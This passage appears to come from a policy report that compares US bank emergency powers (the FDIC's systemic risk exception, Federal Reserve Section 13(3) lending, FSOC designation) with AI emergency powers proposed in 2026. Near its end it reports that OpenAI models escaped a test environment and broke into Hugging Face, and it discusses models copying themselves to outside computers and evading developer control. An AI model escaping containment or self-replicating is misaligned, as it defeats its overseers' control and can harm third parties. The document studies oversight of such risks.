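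The FDIC had also promised uninsured depositors an advance payment, which might have covered many payrolls. On this view, officials should have let the banks open on Monday and used the exception only if the runs spread. The Federal Reserve Board met two hours before the deadline for bids, so officials did not even wait to see them.

The bids are the weakest part of this argument. They were for insured deposits only, so none would have protected the customers officials were worried about. The FDIC received one valid bid and two that the bidders' boards had not approved. None of the three met the least-cost test.

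Size is also a poor guide to contagion. Other banks relied heavily on uninsured deposits and held bonds that had lost value. The Federal Reserve noted that the run had already strained banks with similar clients, even though those banks differed from Silicon Valley Bank in important ways. Signature closed two days after its first heavy withdrawals. If officials had waited until Monday and been wrong, another bank might have been beyond saving by the afternoon. The statute also doesn't require them to wait for more failures, because the test is what would happen if the FDIC kept to the cheapest method.

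On balance, the officials had good grounds for acting that weekend, but it is less clear that they had to protect every dollar of deposits. The Federal Reserve's view that partial protection would not be enough was a judgement about what frightened depositors would do, and no later data can show whether it was right.

### Two audits, 21 months apart

The exception relies heavily on review after the decision, with few checks beforehand other than the three approvals. The Treasury secretary must document each determination, keep the records for GAO, and notify the relevant committees of Congress in writing within three days. GAO must then review the determination and report to Congress. In 2023 the Treasury sent its letters on March 13, the day after the decision.

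GAO published its first report on April 28, 2023, 47 days after the determinations. The leaders of the House Financial Services Committee had asked for it, and GAO finished it in under six weeks. The report gave Congress a good account of who had done what and when, and it criticised bank examiners for not pressing both banks hard enough before they failed. But GAO did not evaluate the analyses behind the determinations, so Congress had no independent opinion on the reasons for them.

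The review required by statute took much longer. GAO began it in August 2023 and published it on January 23, 2025, more than 22 months after the determinations. The law set no deadline. GAO had also been slow to review the 2008 and 2009 uses, publishing that report in April 2010, about 18 months after the determination for Wachovia.

By January 2025, much of the policy debate had moved on. In the summer of 2023, regulators had proposed new capital and debt requirements for large banks, and a Senate committee had approved a bill on the pay of failed banks' executives. The FDIC had finished new rules on planning for large bank failures in June 2024. Yellen had left office three days before the report appeared. A review this late can still help future officials, but it does little to hold those who made the decision accountable.

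### The 2026 deadlines

Congress has since sped up the reviews. The change began as the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act*, which the House passed on December 1, 2025. One supporter said in the debate, according to the Congressional Record, that the bill would give Congress and the public prompt and detailed information after another banking emergency. The measure became section 905 of a much larger housing law, the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (Public Law 119-101), which was enacted on July 11, 2026, without the president's signature.

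The final law kept the House's deadlines. In its *Comparison of Selected Versions of H.R. 6644* (2026), the Congressional Research Service describes section 905 as identical to the version that the House approved in May. The U.S. Congress there requires GAO to report within 60 days of a determination "and again 180 days thereafter". The failed bank's main federal regulator must report within 90 days and again 210 days thereafter. The natural reading is that the second period starts when the first one ends, so the last reports are due about 240 and 300 days after the determination. If the law had applied in 2023, the dates would have been roughly these:

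| Report | Deadline | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, initial | May 11, 2023 | Published April 28, 2023 |
| Regulator, initial | June 10, 2023 | No duty to report under the exception |
| GAO, follow-up | November 7, 2023 | Published January 23, 2025 |
| Regulator, follow-up | January 6, 2024 | No duty to report under the exception |

A regulator can take another 60 days if it is still dealing with a crisis and tells Congress why. GAO cannot.

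Section 905 also widens the reviews. GAO already had to cover the basis for the determination, the purpose of the FDIC's action, and the likely effect on banks and uninsured depositors. It must now examine mismanagement and pay at the bank, failures by its regulator, and the role of others, such as auditors and credit rating agencies. The regulator must hand over three years of examination reports and describe its own shortcomings. It may understate them, but GAO must examine the same shortcomings separately.

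The secrecy rules may be the most useful part for AI, because evidence about a dangerous model may well include methods that nobody should publish. Regulators must publish as much of their reports as possible. If a regulator wants to withhold something, it must consult the senior members of both parties on the House and Senate banking committees. If it then finds a substantial public interest in secrecy, it must still give the committees the material, with a written explanation. A similar rule would have let Congress examine the NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research without making the findings public.

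The new duties still begin only when the secretary makes a determination, so Congress did not close the gap that GAO had found in the 2008 and 2009 rescues. Congress also dropped the second exception in the House's May text, for sales to the very largest banks.

### How much of the speed came from the weekend

About 54 hours passed between the closure of Silicon Valley Bank and Yellen's approval. The formal steps, from the Federal Reserve Board's meeting to her decision, took less than four and a half hours. Officials could move quickly because the statute already specified who had to agree and what their staff had to prove. They did not need permission from a court or consent from the banks' owners.

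The weekend also helped them. Stock markets were closed and most banks did little business, so the situation changed more slowly while staff gathered evidence. The pause was only partial, since the FDIC saw companies starting large withdrawals at other banks during those two days, and everyone involved knew that they had to decide before Monday morning. Closing the bank on Friday had also helped by stopping the run there at once.

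The 2008 decisions also took only a few days, which suggests that the procedure can be quick without a weekend. The Treasury secretary signed the determination for the Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program on a Tuesday, when the banks it covered were open. Unlike on a weekend, lenders and depositors could keep withdrawing money while officials deliberated.

An AI emergency would be more like the 2008 cases, because a model does not slow down on weekends. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the attacks go on for several weeks, so a decision within two days of discovery would still prevent much harm. But two days would be far too long if a system could copy itself to new machines within hours. Even the four and a half hours in 2023 followed a day of drafting by staff who already had live data from the banks.

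A law could create its own pause, for example by letting one official suspend a model for 72 hours while others examined the evidence. The suspension would end automatically unless they agreed on a determination. It would be more disruptive than closing a bank over a weekend, because bank customers expect to wait until Monday, whereas a sudden suspension could cut off a hospital in the middle of a working day, on evidence that only one official had accepted. The temporary order would therefore need its own legal standard. Officials would also need to report each suspension even when no determination followed, or they could keep using short suspensions without ever facing a review.

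## The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power

On the evening the FDIC protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans to banks that were still open. It acted under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which it had used in 2008 to rescue individual firms. The section had few limits until 2010, when Congress outlawed such rescues but let the Federal Reserve keep lending to whole markets. The crises of 2020 and 2023 have tested that compromise.

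### From small merchants to securities firms

The power dates from the Great Depression, when thousands of banks failed and many of the surviving banks became more cautious about lending. On July 9, 1932, Charles Hamlin, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, wrote to the chairman of the Senate banking committee in favour of emergency loans to businesses. Hamlin firmly believed, but could not prove, that many merchants with good collateral were unable to borrow, as Wheelock recounts in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* (2022). Congress granted the power 12 days after Hamlin's letter.

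The Federal Reserve's 12 regional Reserve Banks made only 123 loans under the section between 1932 and 1936, worth $1.5 million in total. Wheelock suggests that demand was low because these loans cost more than loans to banks, and because Congress soon created cheaper ways for businesses to borrow. The Board activated the section again in 1966 and 1969, in case savings institutions needed credit, but the Reserve Banks made no loans.

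A 1991 amendment made the section far more useful by removing a restriction on collateral. Until then, borrowers had to offer the same kinds of collateral that banks used for ordinary Federal Reserve loans, which securities firms did not necessarily hold. Senator Christopher Dodd sponsored the change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020), he wanted the Federal Reserve to be able to lend to securities firms in an event like the 1987 stock market crash. The amendment was part of FDICIA, which also narrowed the FDIC's discretion.

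### What the Board must find

Section 13(3) had four main conditions before 2010, and they still apply:

1. Circumstances must be "unusual and exigent", a phrase the statute does not define.
2. At least five members of the Federal Reserve Board, which has seven seats, must vote for the lending.
3. The Reserve Bank making the loan must have evidence that the borrower cannot get adequate credit from other banks.
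4. The borrower must provide security that satisfies the Reserve Bank.

The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds because, under the Federal Reserve's current rules, the evidence can be about general market conditions or can be the borrower's own written statement. Unlike the FDIC's exception, the section does not ordinarily require a finding that the economy would suffer without the loan.

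The U.S. Code's *Enumerated powers* section lets the Federal Reserve Board authorize emergency lending when governors are missing. If fewer than five are in office, all of them must agree. If some cannot be reached in time, the law accepts fewer votes but requires a stricter finding and a loan that is easier to undo. As few as two governors can then act, but they must agree unanimously that lending is necessary to prevent or reduce serious harm to the economy or financial stability. They must also record that they tried every available means of contacting their colleagues and that the decision could not wait. The Board must be able to demand repayment at any time.

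### Bear Stearns and AIG

The Board needed that exception for its first rescue of 2008. On Friday, March 14, it approved temporary financing for Bear Stearns, an investment bank that had lost the confidence of its lenders. The Federal Reserve's *Record of Policy Actions of the Board of Governors* lists four governors as voting in favour and one, Frederic Mishkin, as absent.

The Board met again at 3:45 on Sunday afternoon, with evidence that Bear Stearns would struggle to repay its debts the next business day. Minutes from the Federal Reserve (2008) show that all five governors, two of them by telephone, approved a nonrecourse loan of up to $30 billion to help JPMorgan buy the firm. The collateral was a pool of Bear Stearns assets that JPMorgan did not want to finance alone. If the collateral fell short, the Reserve Bank could not pursue the borrower for the rest. The minutes list no background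 papers for the decision.

The final loan was $29 billion. Because Section 13(3) allowed loans but not purchases, the Federal Reserve created a company called Maiden Lane, lent it the money, and had it buy the assets.

At the same Sunday meeting where it approved a rescue for one firm, the Board also opened a lending programme for all primary dealers, the large securities firms that trade government debt with the Federal Reserve. Eighteen firms eventually used the programme, and its loans reached $146.6 billion that October. Dodd-Frank later banned emergency lending to rescue a single firm but still allowed programmes for a whole class of firms.

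On September 16, 2008, the Board approved a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG). The minutes in the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Lending* (2008) record that AIG had suffered a "rapid and extreme liquidity shortage" and was about to declare bankruptcy. AIG had to pledge all its assets and give up a 79.9 percent ownership stake, which later led to a lawsuit. The loan needed the votes of all five governors then in office, and all five voted in favour.

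Lending under the section peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. The Congressional Research Service reports that borrowers repaid all of it with interest, and that the Federal Reserve earned more than $30 billion, over half of it from AIG. This suggests that the loans were safer than they had looked, but it does not resolve the complaint that officials had chosen which firms to save.

### Why Lehman Brothers got no rescue

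That complaint was strongest about Lehman Brothers, an investment bank much like Bear Stearns. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, the day before the AIG loan, and the crisis became much worse.

Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers* (2010) that the Federal Reserve could only make short-term loans against adequate collateral, and that Lehman already had access to its emergency programmes. He said Lehman needed new capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts, which no agency had the legal power to provide. The Independent's *Bernanke* (2010) reported his admission that he had not been straightforward with Congress just after the bankruptcy in 2008, because he feared that revealing the limits of the Federal Reserve's power would deepen the panic.

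In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Laurence Ball (2016) rejected the legal explanation after a long study of the documents. He concluded that Lehman had enough collateral to borrow the cash it needed and may have been solvent. A reply on the blog Money and Banking, *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, expressed doubt that Lehman was solvent, that officials could lawfully lend to it if it was not, and that a loan would have done much to limit the crisis.

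The statute's wording gave officials more room than Bernanke's explanation suggests. In 2008 it did not mention solvency, and it let the Reserve Bank decide whether collateral was good enough. Some of the rescues that went ahead also raised concerns about collateral. It is harder to say whether Lehman was solvent, because nobody could value its assets reliably while prices were collapsing.

Section 13(3) did not require the Board to explain a decision not to lend, so officials explained it to the public only later, when they were defending themselves. An AI law could borrow GAO's idea for the FDIC's systemic risk exception and require officials to write a short record whenever they formally consider suspending a model and decide against it.

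### What Dodd-Frank changed

Before 2010, the Federal Reserve could lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation". Under Dodd-Frank, it can lend only through a programme with "broad-based eligibility". Under the current text, published by the Federal Reserve, a programme does not qualify if its purpose is to help a single company avoid bankruptcy, or if it is structured to take assets off a single company's books.

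The statute also bars the Federal Reserve from lending to insolvent borrowers. It counts a firm as insolvent if the firm is in bankruptcy or a similar legal proceeding. That definition would not have excluded Bear Stearns or AIG, since neither was in such a proceeding when it received its loan.

The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance, so the central bank can no longer start one on its own. This requirement would have made little difference in 2008, when the secretary supported all the emergency loans.

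Dodd-Frank also requires the Board to report to Congress within seven days of authorising help, giving its justification, the recipients' names, the terms and the expected cost to taxpayers. The Board must update the figures every 30 days while any loan is outstanding. The Federal Reserve's chair can ask that borrowers' details go only to the leaders of the two banking committees. The public gets the names and amounts a year after the programme ends. GAO may audit the programmes, but not their economic merits. By comparison, the Board approved its report to Congress on the AIG loan on November 3, 2008, seven weeks after the decision to lend, under a law passed in the meantime.

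Under these disclosure duties, a firm that expects its name to be published may avoid borrowing in case lenders see the loan as a sign of weakness, which would defeat the purpose of the programme. The one-year delay is meant to reduce that fear while still giving the public the facts.

Dodd-Frank left the Federal Reserve to write the detailed rules. Its first draft, in 2013, largely repeated the statute's ban on helping "a single and specific company". Several commenters spotted a loophole, which was that the Board could put two failing firms into one programme and call it broad. The final rule closed it. According to the Federal Reserve (2015), a programme is broad-based only if it meets three tests:

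- It is designed to provide cash to an identifiable market or sector of the financial system.
- It is not designed to help any number of specific companies avoid bankruptcy.
- At least five borrowers are eligible.

The Federal Reserve said that the rule would not permit loans like those to Bear Stearns and AIG, even if it combined the two firms in one programme. It also widened the definition of insolvency to cover firms that have generally not been paying their undisputed debts for 90 days. Programmes must charge a penalty rate, which is above the normal market rate, and they end after a year unless five governors and the Treasury secretary renew them. One commenter wanted Congress to vote on each programme, but the Board declined.

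Congress could ban single-firm rescues because Dodd-Frank created another way to deal with a large failing firm. The orderly liquidation authority lets officials place a failing financial company in FDIC receivership instead of bankruptcy. Bernanke agreed that with this authority in place, the Federal Reserve no longer needed the power to lend to individual troubled firms.

### How the limits worked in 2020

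Critics of tighter limits have mostly argued that they would slow the Federal Reserve down. When the House passed a bill with further restrictions in 2015, Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's chair, said it would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis". Jerome Powell, then a governor, thought Dodd-Frank had struck a reasonable balance but opposed going further, because nobody can predict where the next threat will come from. The bill did not become law, so their warnings remain untested, though the limits Dodd-Frank imposed have been in force during two crises.

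In March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted financial markets, the Federal Reserve announced six programmes within a week, all approved by the Treasury secretary. In 2008, it took from March to November to announce six. The Fed moved faster in 2020 partly because four of the programmes closely followed earlier ones. The other two, which bought corporate bonds, had no precedent in 2008.

More programmes followed in April. The Congressional Research Service listed limits of $750 billion for corporate bonds, $600 billion for loans to mid-sized businesses and $500 billion for state and local government debt. The Treasury had pledged $215 billion to cover losses across all the programmes.

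The programme for state and local governments shows how loosely "broad-based" can be interpreted. Section 13(3) lending must provide cash to the financial system, and in March the Congressional Research Service thought that help for states or cities might have trouble meeting the statute's requirements. Two weeks later the Federal Reserve announced the programme, which had political support because Congress had just provided money for such lending in the CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law. Even so, the statute's limits did little to restrict which classes of borrower the Federal Reserve could help.

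The Treasury's approval mattered more at the end of the pandemic lending programmes than at the start. In November 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend the programmes that relied on CARES Act money, although the Federal Reserve wanted to keep them. They expired at the end of the year, while most of the others continued until March 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*. Congress then barred the Federal Reserve from reopening the programmes for corporate bonds, state and local debt, and mid-sized businesses. Elected politicians and their appointee thus restricted the Federal Reserve's emergency lending while the pandemic was getting worse.

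### The Bank Term Funding Program

The Federal Reserve used its emergency lending power again on March 12, 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, to create the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks loans of up to a year. Banks could borrow against safe government bonds that had lost value, so they did not have to sell them at a loss to pay depositors.

Staff wrote a memo to the Board explaining how the programme met each legal requirement. GAO summarised their reasons:

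| Requirement | What the staff relied on |
|---|---|
| Unusual and exigent circumstances | The run had spread to Signature and caused large withdrawals at similar banks |
| Broad-based eligibility | The programme would serve all federally regulated deposit-taking institutions |
| No adequate credit elsewhere | Several sizeable banks could not meet withdrawals, and trying to raise capital had set off the run on Silicon Valley Bank |
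| No insolvent borrowers | Only institutions in generally sound condition could borrow |
| Protection for taxpayers | Low-risk collateral, a claim on the borrower's other assets, and $25 billion from the Treasury |
| Penalty rate | A market benchmark plus 0.1 percentage points |

The evidence for the first three was good, but the last two needed a generous reading. The programme valued bonds at face value, not market price. A bank holding bonds with a face value of $100 million that would sell for only $85 million could borrow the full $100 million. If the bank then failed, the Reserve Bank would have to recover the missing $15 million from the bank's other assets or from the Treasury's money. Staff calculated that the Federal Reserve would avoid losses even if many borrowers defaulted, but this depended on the Treasury's $25 billion, which is also public money. The penalty was also very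 small, at an extra 0.1 percentage points, though staff argued that the loans would still cost banks much more than they paid on the deposits at risk.

Banks had borrowed $79 billion by April 5, and the total had slipped to $74 billion two weeks later.

Dodd-Frank's limits seem to have caused no important delay. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday and the Federal Reserve had a full programme by Sunday, about as quickly as it had acted on Bear Stearns under the old law. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 review also concluded that the changes had not prevented an aggressive response in 2020 or a new programme in 2023.

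That record covers only the easier cases, however, because in both crises many firms needed money at once and the Treasury secretary was willing to help. The limits would matter most if a single large nonbank firm were collapsing, as AIG was, and the Federal Reserve could not lend to it. Officials would then have to rely on the orderly liquidation authority, which they have never used.

The limits were still in force in 2026. In July of that year, a housing law sped up reviews of the FDIC's exception, but the section that did so does not cover Federal Reserve lending, where the seven-day reports were already much faster.

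### A rule for a class of models

The AI equivalent of a rescue for one firm is an order that applies to one company. The Commerce Department's export order of June 2026, for example, applied only to Anthropic and its two newest models. Officials who can issue such orders can punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour, without having to explain what makes one model more dangerous than another.

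Congress could ban such orders, as it banned single-firm rescues, and require officials to state a rule for a class of models, such as any model that has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. Officials would then have to apply the rule to every model in that class, whoever had built it. This is much narrower than halting the whole industry, because the class depends on what a model has done and might at first contain only one model.

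The five-borrower minimum should not carry over to AI emergencies. It suits lending because a programme with only one eligible borrower is probably meant to rescue that borrower, but a danger may be real even if it exists in only one model. Officials could still abuse an emergency rule by writing it to fit a single company, much as the commenters in 2013 feared that the Board would group failing firms together. A better safeguard would require officials to list the other models they had checked against the rule, with the results.

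Writing a fair rule also takes time. Dodd-Frank could ban single-firm rescues partly because it created another procedure for a single failing firm, and an AI law would need a similar procedure for a single model. This could be a 72-hour suspension, which would stop the model while officials worked out which rule it had broken and which other models had broken the same rule.

The reporting schedule would need less adjustment. Officials could explain an order to Congress within seven days, report every 30 days on whether it was still necessary, and publish the details a year after it ended. Congress would have learned of the pause in cryptography research within a week, and the companies' methods could have stayed secret for longer.

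## Designation of firms by the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been unable to rescue an individual firm like AIG, so Congress also tried to keep such firms from needing a rescue. Under section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a nonbank firm for supervision while it is still healthy. The firm must register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days and then follow stricter rules. The Federal Reserve sets these rules, and the Council can recommend that they include capital requirements, limits on debt, a minimum stock of cash and easily sold assets, and a plan for winding the firm up quickly if it fails.

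These measures do little once a panic has begun, because a failing firm can rarely raise capital and a winding-up plan takes months to write. Congress meant them to work years earlier, so it could use a slow procedure that lets the firm argue against designation before it is made final.

### The steps to a designation

The Council has ten voting members: the Treasury secretary, the heads of eight federal financial regulators, and an insurance expert whom the president appoints. State regulators attend without a vote. The Council has few staff of its own and depends on its member agencies. Its budget for fiscal year 2027 is $9.3 million, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

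According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), staff committees watch the markets and report to a committee of senior officials from the member agencies. If a firm looks worrying, the Council reviews it in two stages. The first relies mainly on public information and information other regulators already hold. The second is an in-depth review. The Council notifies the firm at least 60 days before voting on whether to begin the second stage, which gives the firm time to submit evidence and meet the staff.

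The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the Council designate a firm if its financial distress, or the size, nature and mix of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Council must consider ten listed factors and any other risk it thinks relevant. The listed factors include the firm's debts, its links to other large firms and how heavily other agencies already regulate it.

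1. The Council sends the firm a proposed determination with its reasons.
2. The firm has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 30 days of the request. The firm has a right to submit written material, but it may speak only if the Council agrees.
3. The Council announces its final decision within 60 days of the hearing, again with reasons. At least two-thirds of the voting members then serving must be in favour, and the Treasury secretary must be one of them. Members cannot delegate the vote.
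4. The firm has 30 days to sue.
5. The Council reconsiders each designation at least once a year.

Removing a designation takes the same two-thirds vote, so when every seat is filled, four members can keep a firm on the list. The secretary can also do so alone.

### The four designated firms

The Council has designated only four firms under this power, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that none is still designated.

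| Firm | Proposed | Final | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | June 2013 | July 2013 | The Council rescinded the designation in September 2017 |
| General Electric Capital Corporation | June 2013 | July 2013 | The Council rescinded it in June 2016 |
| Prudential Financial | June 2013 | September 2013 | The Council rescinded it in October 2018 |
| MetLife | September 2014 | December 2014 | A court overturned it in March 2016, and the Council dropped its appeal in 2018 |

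The formal steps took about five weeks for AIG and General Electric's finance arm, which did not contest their designations, and about 15 weeks for the two insurers that did. Most of the work came before these steps. MetLife, for example, learned in July 2013 that it was under in-depth review, 17 months before the final vote.

General Electric's case is the best evidence that designation can make a firm safer, because the Council released the company's finance arm from designation after the unit had sold much of its business. The parent company also had commercial reasons to leave finance, so designation was not the only cause of the sales.

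### The emergency exception

A little-known provision, section 113(f), lets the Council designate a firm first and hear its objections afterwards. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must find that skipping or changing the usual notice and hearing is "necessary or appropriate to prevent or mitigate threats" from the firm. The deadlines then become much shorter:

| | Ordinary procedure | Section 113(f) |
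|---|---|---|
| Notice to the firm | Before the final decision, with reasons | Within 24 hours of the waiver |
| Firm's request for a hearing | Within 30 days of notice | Within 10 days of notice |
| Hearing | Within 30 days of the request | Within 15 days of the request |
| Final decision | Within 60 days of the hearing | Within 30 days of the hearing |
| **Longest time from start to finish** | **120 days from notice** | **56 days from the waiver** |

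The Council can also waive its two-stage screening in an emergency, according to a footnote to its guidance in CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations. It must still consult the firm's main financial regulator before making a final determination.

The Council appears never to have used section 113(f). All four designations followed a proposal and a waiting period, and the Council designated no firms during the market panics of March 2020 and March 2023. It would have gained little from an emergency designation, which brings a firm under supervision but gives it no cash, and the firm would still have 180 days to register. The exception is too slow for a run, though it might help with a firm that was weakening over several months.

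### Four versions of the guidance

Congress let the Council decide how to use its power to designate firms, and the Council's approach has changed with the party in the White House. Its 2012 guidance focused on individual firms. Critics objected that a designated firm's rivals could keep selling the same products without the same costs.

In 2019, under President Trump, the Council made it harder to designate a firm. It would first try to address risky activities across a whole market. If many investment funds relied on the same fragile kind of borrowing, for instance, it would ask their regulator to change the rules for all of them before considering any single fund. Before designating a firm, it would also weigh the costs against the benefits and estimate how likely the firm was to get into distress. And it defined a threat to financial stability as something that could do "severe damage"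 to the wider economy.

The Council removed all three hurdles in 2023, under President Biden, and loosened the definition to cover events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. It argued that waiting for other regulators would hinder a timely response, and that nobody could reliably estimate the benefits of preventing something as unpredictable as a financial crisis. It objected to the third hurdle on the grounds that an official estimate of a firm's chance of distress might start a run on the firm.

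On March 25, 2026, the Council voted unanimously to propose restoring earlier hurdles to designating firms. The proposal in the Federal Register would also have the Council consider whether regulation itself threatens stability by holding back economic growth. The main new step is an "off-ramp" after the first stage of review, in which the Council would identify what the firm or its regulators could do to reduce the danger and would generally expect them to do it within 180 days. With the 120 days that the statute allows for notice and hearing, a designation could take ten months, not counting the in-depth review or the earlier attempt to change the rules for the whole market.

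The new version would also be harder to undo. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the 2023 definition of a threat is in a separate document that the Council can depart from freely. The proposal would move that material into an appendix that the Council has promised not to change without public comment.

The Council had not finalized the proposal as of its most recent reported meetings. Comments closed on May 14, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July 15 meeting describes the Council as still working "toward finalizing the guidance". Newsroom America's account of the September 29 meeting mentions no vote on it. The 2023 guidance applies until the Council adopts a final version.

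Congress may put one of the hurdles into law. The *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2026), which the House passed in February, would bar the Council from voting on a proposed designation until it finds that other measures, including a plan from the firm, are impracticable or insufficient. The Council could still move faster by waiving this step under section 113(f).

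### A committee that never met

*Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies*, published in July 2026 by CIGFO, the joint council of the financial agencies' inspectors general, found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation.

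The auditors accepted this. Other committees were monitoring risks, and the member agencies said in a questionnaire that the Council could do its job without the meetings. The auditors suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a firm is under in-depth review. The change is sensible, but the assurance that the Council can do without the meetings comes largely from its own members. That assurance also does not explain why no firm had reached in-depth review in more than four years.

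The audit was supposed to judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate to deal with threats, but the auditors declined to reach a conclusion because the Council had proposed to replace the guidance. Congress therefore still had no independent view of whether the procedure worked 28 months after the auditors set up their working group in March 2024.

### Whether the bar is too high

Opponents of the 2026 proposal fear that it will leave the power unused. In *Comment to FSOC*, Public Citizen and two other advocacy organisations object that it would make risky firms harder to designate. In *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise is more neutral but also expects a longer and narrower path to designation. The requirement to estimate a firm's chance of distress looks especially doubtful. AIG had a top credit rating until 2005, and anyone estimating its chance of collapse then would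 probably have judged it remote.

Opponents of designation argue that it can burden a firm without making anyone safer. In American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, FDIC chairman Travis Hill says that forecasting the effects of a firm's distress is extremely difficult, so designation "inevitably results in picking winners and losers". He also doubts that rules for large banks can work for many other kinds of business. ICI (2025), the investment fund industry's trade group, makes a similar complaint about remedies aimed at bank runs. The complaint has merit, even though fund companies have an obvious interest in avoiding supervision. Designating a firm achieves little if the Federal Reserve's rules would not reduce that firm's particular risk. A cost-benefit analysis would at least make the Council examine whether the rules would do so.

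Both sides also say their approach is faster. The 2023 Council thought trying other remedies first would cause delay. *Rep. Foster's Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, describes designation itself as so lengthy that it may delay a quicker response. Foster, the Democrat who sponsored the House bill, is probably right where a firm's regulator is willing to act and has the necessary powers. Where no regulator is both willing and able to act, trying the alternatives first wastes time.

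Strict standards for designation cannot fully explain why no firms are currently designated. The Council designated no firms in the five years after MetLife's designation, when the looser 2012 guidance was still in force, or after the 2023 guidance took effect in January 2024. Whatever the guidance, officials must also be willing to impose costs on a powerful firm that has not yet done any harm.

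### Deciding in advance which AI developers are covered

An AI law could have an agency designate covered developers before any emergency, with notice, a hearing and an annual review. In a crisis, officials would then have to show only that a covered developer's model was dangerous enough to justify an order. The developer could dispute the danger, but the two sides would not have to spend the first day arguing about whether the law applied, as they might under existing powers such as the 1934 communications law.

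The Council's record suggests that an AI law should not require a vote on every company. In calm times, officials can always find a reason to wait, because designation imposes immediate costs to prevent a hypothetical danger. Congress took a simpler approach to large banks by letting the Council require reports from any bank holding company with at least $250 billion in assets, without first voting to designate it. An AI law could likewise cover every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The agency would vote only on exceptions, such as a smaller developer with an unusually dangerous model.

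Some dangerous systems would still belong to firms that nobody had thought to cover. For example, a list of frontier developers would probably omit the mid-sized licensee in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. Section 113(f) offers a way to add such a firm immediately, notify it within a day and hear its objections afterwards.

The later deadlines would have to be shorter for an emergency order. If they had applied to the export order that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, the company might have waited until August 7 for a final decision. That eight-week wait is tolerable for a firm that has six months to register with a supervisor, but a developer whose models are already offline would need a hearing within days.

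## Emergency powers over AI proposed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The same month, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills that would create emergency powers over AI. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model before it causes a disaster. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut a model down after an incident.

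The disclosure probably added urgency, but it does not fully explain either bill. The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The text of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, ten days before Roll Call described the bill in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

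### The finding behind a FRONTIER Act order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop a training run or shut off a model that only the company's own staff use. A narrower order could, for instance, forbid the use of a model for hacking but let hospitals keep using it for paperwork.

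The definition of catastrophic risk depends on the size of the harm and on what the model does. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count towards the billion. The model must do one of the following:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that the public could not get elsewhere;
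- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it is imminent if it is "present or impending". These terms leave much to the Secretary's judgment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count as "present or impending", but it would justify an order only if the Secretary could also connect it to harm on the required scale.

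The power covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue. Some of the bill's other duties, such as hiring an independent verifier, apply only to companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to a summary of the bill by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the power would not cover a dangerous model that needed less computing power.

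Before making a finding, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints. The Secretary does not need anyone's agreement. By contrast, a bank rescue under the systemic risk exception needs the approval of two boards and a cabinet secretary.

### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the finding. This requires a preliminary determination that the risk exists, but no technical assessment. The company normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.

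The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and may appoint the hearing officer. The department must show the company all the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after the hearing or after the company has let the deadline pass. The Secretary must then make the full finding in a written statement that gives the facts and the main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

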